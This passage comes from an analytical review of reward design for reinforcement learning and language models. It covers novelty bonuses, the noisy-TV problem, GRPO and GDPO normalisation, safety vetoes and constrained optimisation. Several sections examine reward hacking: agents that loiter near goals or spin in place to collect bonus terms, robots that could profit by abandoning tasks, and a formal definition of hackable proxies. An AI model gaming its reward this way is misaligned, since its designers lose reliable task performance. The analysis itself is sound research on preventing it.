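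Each cell in the table gives the result for TTT-Discover, then CURIO, averaged over three runs with the same budget. The goal of the Hadamard task is to find a matrix with a large determinant. The last column uses single-cell data that the model did not train on.

| Model | Erdős (lower is better) | Hadamard (higher is better) | Noise removal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.380995 / 0.380932 | 0.581 / 0.605 | 0.647 / 0.717 |
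| 14B | 0.380979 / 0.380919 | 0.586 / 0.606 | 0.701 / 0.722 |
| 235B | 0.380918 / 0.380880 | 0.785 / 0.928 | 0.725 / 0.741 |

CURIO did better in every cell except packing circles into a square, where the two methods tied. Feng and colleagues report only averages, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. They also chose the starting weight for most tasks by trying several values on the same tasks, which favours CURIO. The largest weight they tried, 0.8, did worse than no bonus on some tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own 8B result on the Erdős problem was 0.380932, the same as CURIO's average, though theirs was not an average of three runs.

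CURIO's programs also varied more, by a measure based on their length, number of lines and characters. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas in the programs may not have differed, and that a step with a large prediction error isn't necessarily new or useful.

### When more updates make results worse

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) found that training on the test problems soon became harmful. Barnes took a version of gpt-oss-120b already trained on 80 KernelBench tasks and updated it with GRPO on five new ones, using 160 attempts per update. An attempt succeeded if its kernel was correct and faster than the standard version. In one run, the success rate peaked at 42.5 percent after two updates and fell to 36.3 percent after the third. When Barnes trained on one task at a time, performance peaked within two updates on four of the five tasks. Lower learning rates did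 not solve the problem.

Barnes calls this over-sharpening, meaning that the updates concentrate probability on mediocre solutions that happened to succeed early. A further test seems to contradict this explanation. Barnes reports that the correlation between a kernel's improbability under the model and its speed became more negative as training continued. If those quantities are labelled correctly, the model increasingly gave faster kernels higher probability than slower ones, but Barnes interprets the result as showing the opposite.

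The headline comparison also overstates the harm, because it compares two different measures. The best checkpoints succeeded on an average of 30.6 percent of individual attempts, while taking the best of 64 samples without training gave at least one success on 100 percent of tasks. The model without these updates succeeded on 39.8 percent of individual attempts, so training lowered the success rate by about nine points. For a search that keeps only its best result, it would be more relevant to compare the best kernels found with and without training.

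Barnes attributes the difference from TTT-Discover mainly to how much information the reward provides. Barnes argues that a model learns what it can from a continuous score such as speed within one or two updates, whereas scientific discovery has sparse rewards and needs longer training. This explanation doesn't fit well, because TTT-Discover also uses continuous scores, including kernel speed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report a comparison with sampling at the same budget in all four fields, although Barnes writes that TTT-Discover lacks one.

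The other differences that Barnes lists are more convincing. Barnes used plain GRPO, did not reuse earlier solutions, and made 320 attempts in total instead of 25,600. In TTT-Discover's tests, training on the average reward without reuse was also hardly better than sampling. The tasks differed too. On Barnes's five tasks, 16 samples almost always included a successful kernel, so training had little to add. On TriMul, the best of 25,600 samples was still nearly four times slower than the best human entry.

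## Robots and simulated agents paid for reaching unfamiliar states

CURIO's bonus for hard-to-predict steps is a kind of novelty term that researchers developed largely on video games and simulated mazes. Recent robot experiments have found little benefit from such terms, even though robots would seem to need them more, since they seldom succeed at first. One of these experiments also shows that a novelty term can grow far beyond its intended size while its weight stays the same.

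### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a count of visits. An agent gets a bonus of β/√N for its Nth visit to a state. The formula uses a square root because statistical uncertainty about what happens in a state shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus for the hundredth visit is therefore a tenth of the bonus for the first, without anyone changing β.

Plain counts fail in large environments because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that gives each screen of a game a probability, and measured how much that probability rises once the model has seen the screen again. If ρ is the probability before and ρ′ the probability after, the estimated count is

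N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101, the formula gives exactly 1, the correct count for a screen seen once in a hundred. A new screen that resembles earlier ones also gets a count above zero.

They tested the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so far apart that most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), bonuses based on estimated counts matched newer ones on this game when every method used the same underlying agent.

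### The noisy television

Prediction error is another measure of novelty. A network predicts what the agent will see after its next action, and the agent receives a bonus equal to the error. The error tends to be large in places the agent has seldom visited, because the network has trained on little data from them. But it also stays large wherever the outcome is random, no matter how often the agent has been there.

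*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent earned a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal in the farthest room. With this reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With an added bonus for observations it predicted poorly, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Because the next picture was unpredictable, the agent could keep earning the bonus by changing channels. Learning slowed drastically, although in some trials the agent eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

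An agent can be distracted in the same way without a television. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a similar bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so at the boundary the agent could not predict which room it would be in next.

This example comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, which proposed a different prediction task:

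1. A target network with random, permanently fixed parameters converts each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has collected.
3. The bonus is the predictor's squared error on the current observation.

The predictor's error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is, because the predictor gets the numbers right only for observations like those it has trained on. The numbers can therefore be useful even though they have no meaning of their own. Since the right answer depends only on the current observation, randomness in what happens next can't keep the error high.

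With this bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation. An average human scores 4,753. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In Pitfall!, another Atari game, the agent found no positive rewards with or without the bonus.

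Random network distillation does not fully solve the television problem. A screen that keeps showing new pictures keeps earning the agent a bonus, because the predictor does badly on pictures it has not seen before. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), a television that the agent could watch at any time attracted more of the bonus than anything else in the maze. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a noisy television reduced the success of an agent with this bonus by about 11 percent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the problem as still open and proposes rewarding the agent for reductions in prediction error instead. Random pictures would then earn nothing, because the predictor never gets better at them.

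### A bonus worth a tenth of a success

In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) applies random network distillation to a robot policy that learns online. The study appeared in November. It is preliminary, and all its experiments were run in simulation. The policy is GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of movements. It earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

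Such policies usually explore through random noise in their movements. Noise produces variations on what the robot already does, but it seldom produces a new sequence of many steps. Yardımcı therefore keeps the noise and adds a bonus, so that the reward each time the policy chooses its next movements is

r + β · max(z, 0), with z = (e − a)/s

Here r is the task reward, e is the predictor's error, and a and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent errors. The robot earns a bonus only in states more novel than the recent average.

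This bonus does not fade as one based on counts does. The errors shrink as the predictor learns, but a and s shrink with them, so z keeps roughly the same spread. If z follows a bell curve, max(z, 0) averages about 0.4 throughout training. This is partly deliberate. Yardımcı keeps rewarding novelty after the robot has solved a task because a faster solution may exist and a real robot's surroundings keep changing.

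The task reward still has to outweigh the bonus, or the robot might drop objects or leave its workspace just because the result is new. Yardımcı sets β once, at the start of training, so that the bonus over an average episode equals a tenth of the reward for one success.

### How an unchanged weight can outbid the task

To check whether the bonus would stay at that level, Yardımcı replayed 900 stored episodes in 205 rounds, updating the statistics and training the predictor in each round. When a and s started at values from the first batch of data, the bonus for a full-length episode dropped to 0.04–0.05 of a success over the next four rounds, probably because the predictor improved faster than the running mean could follow. It then averaged 0.08–0.09 of a success. When a and s started at their defaults of 0 and 1, the bonus averaged 2.3 to 2.9 successes from the fifth round on.

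Yardımcı doesn't explain the difference, but the formula suggests a cause. With the default values, z is the raw error in the first round. If raw errors are small, β has to be large to bring the bonus up to a tenth of a success. The statistics then adjust to the data and z grows to its normal size, but β remains large. The table shows this for an episode with 32 movement choices, as in the study, and an invented average raw error of 0.016.

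| Starting values of a and s | Average max(z, 0), first round | β | Average max(z, 0), later | Bonus per episode, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From data | 0.4 | 0.0078 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.016 | 0.195 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

If the raw errors had been large instead, the same mistake would have made β too small and the bonus negligible.

If the novelty bonus averages 0.1 per episode, the robot would need to find 11 times the average amount of novelty to make up for forgoing a guaranteed success. At 2.5, it would need only 1.4 times the average. The larger bonus could even discourage the robot from finishing the task. If success ends the episode and the robot collects the bonus at a steady rate, a success halfway through earns 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, while a failure that lasts the full episode earns 2.5.

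Even with a novelty bonus of a tenth, the robot can get more reward by abandoning some tasks. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, doubling its novelty raises its average reward by 0.1, while giving up every success lowers it by only 0.05.

Group normalisation was the cause in Yu Wang's experiment but not here, because Yardımcı trains with PPO. The weight β keeps its effect, but the quantity it multiplies changes size. Burda and colleagues had warned that the scale of prediction errors varies greatly over time and between environments, and they also divided their bonus by a running standard deviation. The replay shows that this division can itself cause drift if the designer sets the weight before the statistics have settled.

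### Venture's first training runs

Yardımcı has so far compared one training run with the bonus and one without it. Both runs started from a version of GR00T that its developers had fine-tuned on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Both then trained on 90 other LIBERO tasks, 65 of which the starting policy had failed in all ten attempts.

The bonus produced no gain on those 65 tasks, where it was supposed to help most. The robot succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with the bonus and 5 of 1,106 without it.

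The novelty measure recognised unfamiliar tasks. After training on episodes of solved tasks, the predictor rated an episode of an unsolved task as more novel than one of a solved task 82 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the robot doesn't choose its tasks. If an unfamiliar scene earns a bonus whatever the arm does, the bonus gives the arm little guidance toward a solution. Yardımcı plans to reward learning progress if the robot reaches more novel states without solving more tasks, and to raise β if it doesn't reach more novel states. The published results don't show which of these happened.

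The ten original tasks were left out of training to test whether the robot would forget them. The starting policy solved 74 of 100 episodes. An epoch is one batch of attempts and the updates based on it.

| Episodes solved out of 100 | Epoch 92 | Epoch 184 | Epoch 368 | Epoch 460 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | 73 | 73 | 68 | 75 |
| Without the bonus | 63 | 60 | 59 | 66 |

The final difference of nine episodes could be due to chance (p = 0.12). When Yardımcı ran the starting policy three times on the same object placements, it solved 74, 75 and 67 episodes, a range of eight. At most, the bonus prevented some forgetting, since the robot ended up no better at these tasks than when it started.

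Yardımcı also trained for 92 epochs with half and double the bonus weight, and tested all the versions on 300 episodes. The robot solved 199 without the bonus, 209 with half the weight, 215 with the full weight and 218 with double. The scores rise with the weight, as they would if the bonus protected old skills, but each comes from a single training run, and the starting policy solved 231, more than any of these versions.

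### A novelty bonus that did worse than noise

Results were less encouraging in a larger comparison. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) trained another vision-language-action model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, on 120 altered LIBERO tasks. It compared ordinary action noise, random network distillation and the paper's own method, which rewrites the robot's instructions. The table gives success rates in percent. On the hard tasks, the starting policy succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

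| Training | Hard | Medium | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 45.1 | 94.3 | 43.5 |
| Action noise | 13.3 | 78.2 | 96.0 | 58.4 |
| Novelty bonus | 10.5 | 77.5 | 90.9 | 55.5 |
| Rewritten instructions | 19.5 | 85.2 | 97.5 | 63.3 |

The novelty bonus did slightly worse than noise at every level of difficulty. The overall gap of 2.9 points is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it is weak evidence that the bonus does harm, but there is no sign that it helped. On easy tasks, the robot finished below its starting level, which doesn't fit the Venture result that hinted a bonus protects old skills. Jiang and colleagues do not report the weight on the bonus, and a better weight might have changed the result.

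They conclude that rewarding unfamiliar states doesn't necessarily produce the behaviour that completes a task. A robot arm can reach many unfamiliar positions, but very few of them bring it closer to closing a microwave.

Their own method makes the robot try something different by rewording its instructions. When told to "close the microwave", the untrained robot grabbed a nearby mug. A vision-language model analyzed recordings of such failures and proposed other wordings. With "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the robot sometimes closed the door, and training could then reinforce those successes. Like TTT-Discover's rule for choosing starting points, this method adds no reward term for the agent to exploit. But it can only elicit movements the robot can already make, whereas a novelty bonus might in principle teach new ones.

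Giving the bonus only for successful attempts, as Hu and colleagues do for language models, would avoid rewarding aimless movement, but the robot would then receive no bonus on tasks it never completes.

### Evolving the weights

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary algorithms to choose how the weights should change during training. These algorithms test a set of candidates and use the results to propose better ones. With the symbols simplified, the reward is

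R = T + 0.003(w<sub>A</sub>A + w<sub>N</sub>N + w<sub>P</sub>P)

- T combines success and speed. A success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / steps allowed), and a failure earns 0.
- A, for agency, is 1 whenever the agent's action changes its position, its direction or what it is carrying.
- N, for novelty, is 1/√N<sub>s</sub>, where N<sub>s</sub> is the number of visits to the current state.
- P, for proximity, rises from 0 to 1 as the agent gets closer to the goal.

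The agent receives the speed part of T only when it succeeds, so failing quickly earns nothing. Even the slowest success earns 0.1. The agent receives A, N and P at every step.

The agents worked in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key behind one door, use it to open another, and then pick up a ball. Each schedule set the three weights at five points during training and interpolated linearly between them. The search trained a new agent for every candidate schedule and scored it on T alone. With 15 generations of up to 12 candidates, this took up to 180 training runs for each algorithm and task.

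Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten agents with each winning schedule, using different random seeds, including the one used in the search. The table gives their average task reward. The last three schedules were designed by hand. The "developmental" one moves from agency to novelty to proximity, following a theory of how motivation develops in mammals.

| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
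| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Developmental | 0 | 0 |
| Developmental, reversed | 0 | 0.628 |

The best evolved schedules beat the task reward alone by 0.076 and 0.031. With ten agents each, these gains are about 1.5 and 0.7 standard errors, so chance could explain both. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests, saying that ten seeds may be too few. In KeyCorridor, the search also found its best schedules in the first batch of candidates, and later generations did not improve on them.

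With equal weights, the success rate fell to zero for an agent that could otherwise solve both tasks. At least two loopholes may explain this. An agent can collect A by turning on the spot, and it can collect P by waiting across a wall from the goal, because P depends on grid distance and ignores walls. Neither term is potential-based.

With large weights, an agent would earn more reward by loitering near the goal than by finishing. If A and P are both close to 1 and both weights equal w, an agent near the goal earns about 0.006w per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a long wait is worth up to about 0.6w. Finishing is worth at most 1, so waiting yields more once w exceeds roughly 1.7, and the search allowed weights of up to about 10. The study doesn't give the size of the equal weights or describe what the failed agents did, so this remains a guess.

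All the evolved schedules started by giving novelty the largest weight. In KeyCorridor, the CMA-ES and xNES schedules then shifted weight toward proximity. The DE and L-SHADE schedules still gave novelty the largest weight, and seven of the ten agents trained with them ended with a score of zero. The KeyCorridor results seem to support reducing novelty's weight later in training, but in DoorKey three of the four schedules ended with novelty weighted most and still did at least as well as the task reward alone.

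The published schedules show only the relative weights, which can be misleading. CMA-ES and xNES found the same proportions in KeyCorridor but scored 0.902 and 0.755, perhaps because the absolute weights differed. The novelty bonus, N, also shrinks as visits accumulate. DoorKey has 36 squares, four directions, a key that is carried or not, and a door that is open or closed, which makes at most 576 states. Over two million training steps, the average state gets at least 3,400 visits. After that many visits, N is below 0.02, while A is still 1 for every turn. Novelty may therefore add almost nothing to the agent's reward even when a schedule ends with novelty as its largest weight.

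## How to combine and weight the terms

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's evolutionary search took more training runs than most developers could carry out with a large model, so developers need some idea of what a weight will do before they train with it. A weight's effect depends partly on geometry and partly on where the training algorithm applies it.

### Why behaviour can switch abruptly

The table gives the reward S − λC for three invented policies on a programming task. "Guess" submits the first idea, "check" runs one quick test, and "thorough" tests everything.

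| Policy | Success | Cost | Reward at λ = 0.74 | Reward at λ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.126 | **0.124** |
| Check | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Thorough | 0.80 | 0.9 | **0.134** | 0.116 |

Raising λ by 0.02 changes the best policy from thorough work to guessing, and success falls from 80 to 20 percent. Checking is not the best policy at any value of λ.

To see why, plot each policy as a point, with its average cost on one axis and its average success on the other. An agent can also choose between two policies at random before each task, and by changing the probabilities it can reach any point on the line segment between them. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. With a finite number of states and actions, this set is a polygon.

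All points with the same weighted reward lie on a straight line whose slope is λ. Maximising the reward means moving that line toward higher success and lower cost as far as it can go while still touching the polygon, normally at a corner. As λ changes, the same corner stays best over a range of values, and then the best policy jumps to the next corner. Checking is never best because it lies inside the polygon. A fair coin toss between guessing and thorough work has the same average cost as checking, 0.5, but succeeds more often, 50 percent of the time.

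Training may not follow the jump exactly, because it moves in small steps from wherever the model starts and can stop short of the best policy. A large model can also learn many policies between these extremes, which would make the jumps smaller. Even so, a designer who halves a weight and sees no change can't conclude that halving it again will be harmless.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

The same geometry limits how safe any proxy can be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. If one is the proxy and the other is the real goal, a policy that scores better on the proxy can do worse on the goal.

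"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state.

The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, some change of policy increases one expected reward and decreases the other.

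For a composite reward, this means that almost any added term makes hacking possible in principle. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an agent works thoroughly but then idles until its budget runs out. It earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. An agent that never idles, but works thoroughly on 99 percent of tasks and guesses on the rest, earns about 0.705, though it succeeds slightly less often. The less successful agent earns the higher proxy reward, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, but few designers would object to this trade. The theorem doesn't show how much harm a proxy will do or whether training will find the harmful policies, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of hackability as conservative.

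Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies can avoid the result, but restricting it to policies that already score well on the proxy does not. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose owner values each clean room equally. If the robot can only clean or skip each room, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

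This protection disappears when the agent can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic nine times out of ten, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.9 on the proxy that ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0, even though it cleans more rooms on average. Language models sample their tokens at random, so the finite case offers little reassurance about them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward, is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. An agent that gives up a little success to save time would not be hacking if it still earned more true reward than the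 base policy. The Llama model that became much less accurate on GSM8K under a flat length penalty would count as hacking. The later definition is more useful for choosing weights because a designer can test a policy against it.

### Normalising each term separately

Under GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel a weight, so the weight may not have the effect the geometry predicts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, is motivated by another problem with this division. Suppose a group has two attempts and two possible rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first attempt earns nothing, the second gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

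GDPO avoids this by changing the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
2. It multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up.
3. It normalises these sums across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The table gives the advantages of the two attempts. (Liu and colleagues print 0.707 where the table has 1, because they use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

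| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

Another example from Liu and colleagues is wrong. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three attempts that each have a total reward of 1, where two attempts earned one reward and the third earned the other. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites for each attempt, so they add up to zero.

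Because GDPO applies the weights after the division, they keep their effect when every attempt in a group fails. With a weight of 0.1, the four failures in the earlier example of a prediction bonus would get advantages between −0.13 and +0.13 before step 3, instead of between −1.34 and +1.34. But if every attempt in the batch fails, only the bonus varies, and step 3 cancels its weight again by dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

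Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *BalCapRL*, apply GDPO to image captions, which they score for accuracy, coverage and language quality. They prove that under GRPO a caption's advantage depends on its scores only through their total, so two captions with different strengths can get the same advantage. They report that GDPO does better. But a designer who adds up weighted scores has already decided that equal totals are equally good, so this isn't obviously a fault. A more convincing objection to GRPO is that it can lose the difference between a total of 1 and a total of 2.

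### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. The table gives results for the 1.5B model, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

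On a 3B model, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format.

The zero shows that simply removing the division can be risky, even though Cursor did so and it stopped the collapse in Yu Wang's experiment. In the experiment that produced the zero, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The division's magnifying effect was disastrous when the small term was a bonus for easy predictions, but it may be how the model learned the format under GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to instability.

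They then trained three models on competition mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME 2024, then the share of answers over the limit. In the last row, only correct answers could earn the length point.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
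| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, gated | 55.4% / 85.6% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |

Without gating, all three models became less accurate on AIME during training, and GDPO only made the drop smaller. Across all five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO had fewer answers over the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. With gating, the 7B model trained with GDPO was more accurate on AIME than it was before training, and most of its answers stayed within the limit.

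Liu and colleagues also tried to protect accuracy by reducing the weight on length. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They conclude that a model maximises the easier reward first, whatever its weight. GDPO's weights don't normally cancel, so cancelling can't fully explain why the smaller cuts had so little effect.

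A rough calculation suggests that even the smallest weight was large. With GRPO, the 7B model lost 5.2 points of accuracy on AIME while bringing 83.5 percent of its answers under the limit. If the training problems had a similar tradeoff, this change raised the average reward at any length weight above 0.052/0.835, or about 0.06, and all four weights were well above that. With gating, where a wrong answer earns nothing for being short, reducing the weight did steadily loosen the limit.

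On programming problems, Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models wrote programs with fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often.

### Changing the reward as the agent improves

Alibaba's MAI Team argues in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* that GDPO changes the weights the designer chose. GDPO divides each term by its standard deviation within a group, which enlarges the effect of terms that vary little. This can reverse the ranking of two attempts.

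Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, is over the length limit. Each answer earns 1 if it is correct, plus 0.75 if it is within the limit, whether or not it is correct.

| Answers | Reward | GRPO | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct and short | 1.75 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| One correct and long | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.98 |
| Four wrong and short | 0.75 | −0.87 | −0.72 |

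The long correct answer earns more reward than the wrong ones, yet GDPO discourages it more strongly. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, the long correct answer's advantage rises to +0.42 and that of the wrong answers falls to −1.58. This may partly explain why gating helped GDPO so much.

The Alibaba team's own method, CARE, keeps the ordinary sum but changes its terms according to the success rate of each group of attempts. A single batch can therefore contain all three kinds of reward.

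| Share of attempts that succeed | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below a lower threshold | Success + λ<sub>1</sub> × verified progress |
| Between the thresholds | Success only |
| At or above an upper threshold | Success − λ<sub>2</sub> × cost |

The agent gets partial credit on tasks it can hardly do and is penalized for inefficiency only on tasks it can do reliably. Every few updates, a language model uses training statistics and results from a separate set of tasks to adjust the thresholds and weights within fixed ranges. ACOER's controller, by contrast, follows a fixed rule.

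At or above the upper threshold p, CARE also sets a floor under the divisor:

√(p(1 − p))

CARE's floor on the divisor is the standard deviation of success in a group where a share p of attempts succeed, so it is 0.4 when p is 0.8. Suppose every attempt succeeds, λ<sub>2</sub> is 0.1, and the costs have a standard deviation of 0.2. The rewards then have a standard deviation of 0.02. GRPO divides by 0.02, which gives the advantages a standard deviation of about 1. CARE divides by 0.4, which gives them a standard deviation of 0.05. Doubling λ<sub>2</sub> would raise this to 0.1, so the weight has its intended effect again.

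Failure still affects the advantage far more than differences in cost do. If one attempt in ten fails, the success term alone gives the failed attempt an advantage of −0.9/0.4 = −2.25.

The floor does not apply below the upper threshold. When every attempt in a group fails, the weight on progress cancels, as it did in Yu Wang's experiment, so the language model that adjusts the weight has no influence on that group. This may matter less here, because verified progress is more closely related to completing the task than correct predictions are. But if the measure of progress is faulty, a small λ<sub>1</sub> won't limit the damage.

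The team trained a 27B model in four environments with CARE, with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with CARE without the floor. Full CARE matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 32.5 percent fewer output tokens. Without the floor, answers were even shorter but accuracy was substantially lower. These results come from smoothed training curves rather than tests on new tasks, and the team did not test the floor without the three-part schedule. Still, they show that magnifying efficiency differences can reduce accuracy in a much larger model than those Wang used.

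### Violations that no gain should offset

Some failures shouldn't be offset by high scores on other terms. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a 9B model to talk with a simulated dementia patient, as a practice partner for student caregivers. They scored the conversation's progress, manner and effect on the patient. They also checked for safety violations, such as coercion that upset the patient further.

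If safety is one more term in a sum, good scores on the other terms can outweigh a violation, and GDPO doesn't prevent this. Suppose all terms have equal weight and half the attempts in a group contain a violation, so each violation contributes −1. A violating attempt that scores one standard deviation above average on three quality terms gets +3 from them, for a total of +2, so training reinforces it. Even if it were the only violation among eight attempts, its total would be +0.35.

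Song and colleagues use a veto that replaces a violating attempt's advantage from the other terms with a fixed negative number, −λ, at every turn. They write that a violating attempt therefore always ranks below every safe one in its group. But by their formulas, a safe attempt's advantage can be as low as −5, so this is guaranteed only if λ is greater than 5.

| Training | Care quality | Conversations with a violation |
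|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto alone made the agent safer but slightly worse at its job. The full method recovered the loss by also rewarding each turn that reduced the patient's distress or resistance, and by using ranks instead of standardised scores. Most turns change nothing, so most attempts tie at zero. If seven of eight attempts tie and one does better, standardising gives the seven −0.38 each, while ranking gives them −0.14. The veto also depends on detecting violations. One language model did this in training and another in the evaluation, so any harm that both overlook would be neither penalised nor counted.

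### Constraints instead of weights

A designer can also set a limit on cost and let the algorithm find the weight. In the example of guessing, checking and thorough work, suppose the average cost must not exceed 0.5. The best policy is to toss a fair coin between guessing and thorough work, but no fixed λ makes this the only optimal policy. An algorithm that raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below would bring λ close to 0.75. It might then alternate between the two policies instead of settling on a mixture, but its average cost would be about 0.5. A limit is also easier to choose than a weight, because a designer is more likely to know the available budget than how much success a token is worth.

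*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of using a constraint to control novelty. It describes an agent that can earn a task reward at the top of a map. Dots appear in new places along a corridor at the bottom in every episode, so the agent can keep earning a novelty bonus there. When the bonus had a fixed weight, the agent spent time in the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus.

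EIPO maximises task reward plus novelty, on the condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on that reward alone. Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy would earn, so EIPO estimates it by training a second policy.

1. One policy trains on the task reward only.
2. Another trains on (1 + α) times the task reward plus the novelty bonus.
3. If the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, α rises, which reduces the relative weight of novelty. If it earns more, α falls.
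4. The algorithm alternates between the two policies, switching when the current one stops improving.

The researchers tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with random network distillation as the bonus. A run with a fixed-weight bonus beat a run without the bonus with probability 0.49, so the bonus made no difference overall. With EIPO, the probability was 0.65. No single weight worked in every game. On a selection of games, EIPO did better than a fixed-weight bonus even when the researchers tuned the weight for each game. It also usually beat a bonus that declined on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, which means that exploration became more useful late in training in those games.

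EIPO did about as well as a fixed bonus on the games where novelty helps most, so its main benefit was avoiding harm on the other games. Its gains were less consistent when it used a different novelty bonus, possibly because α's starting value and how fast it changed no longer suited the bonus.

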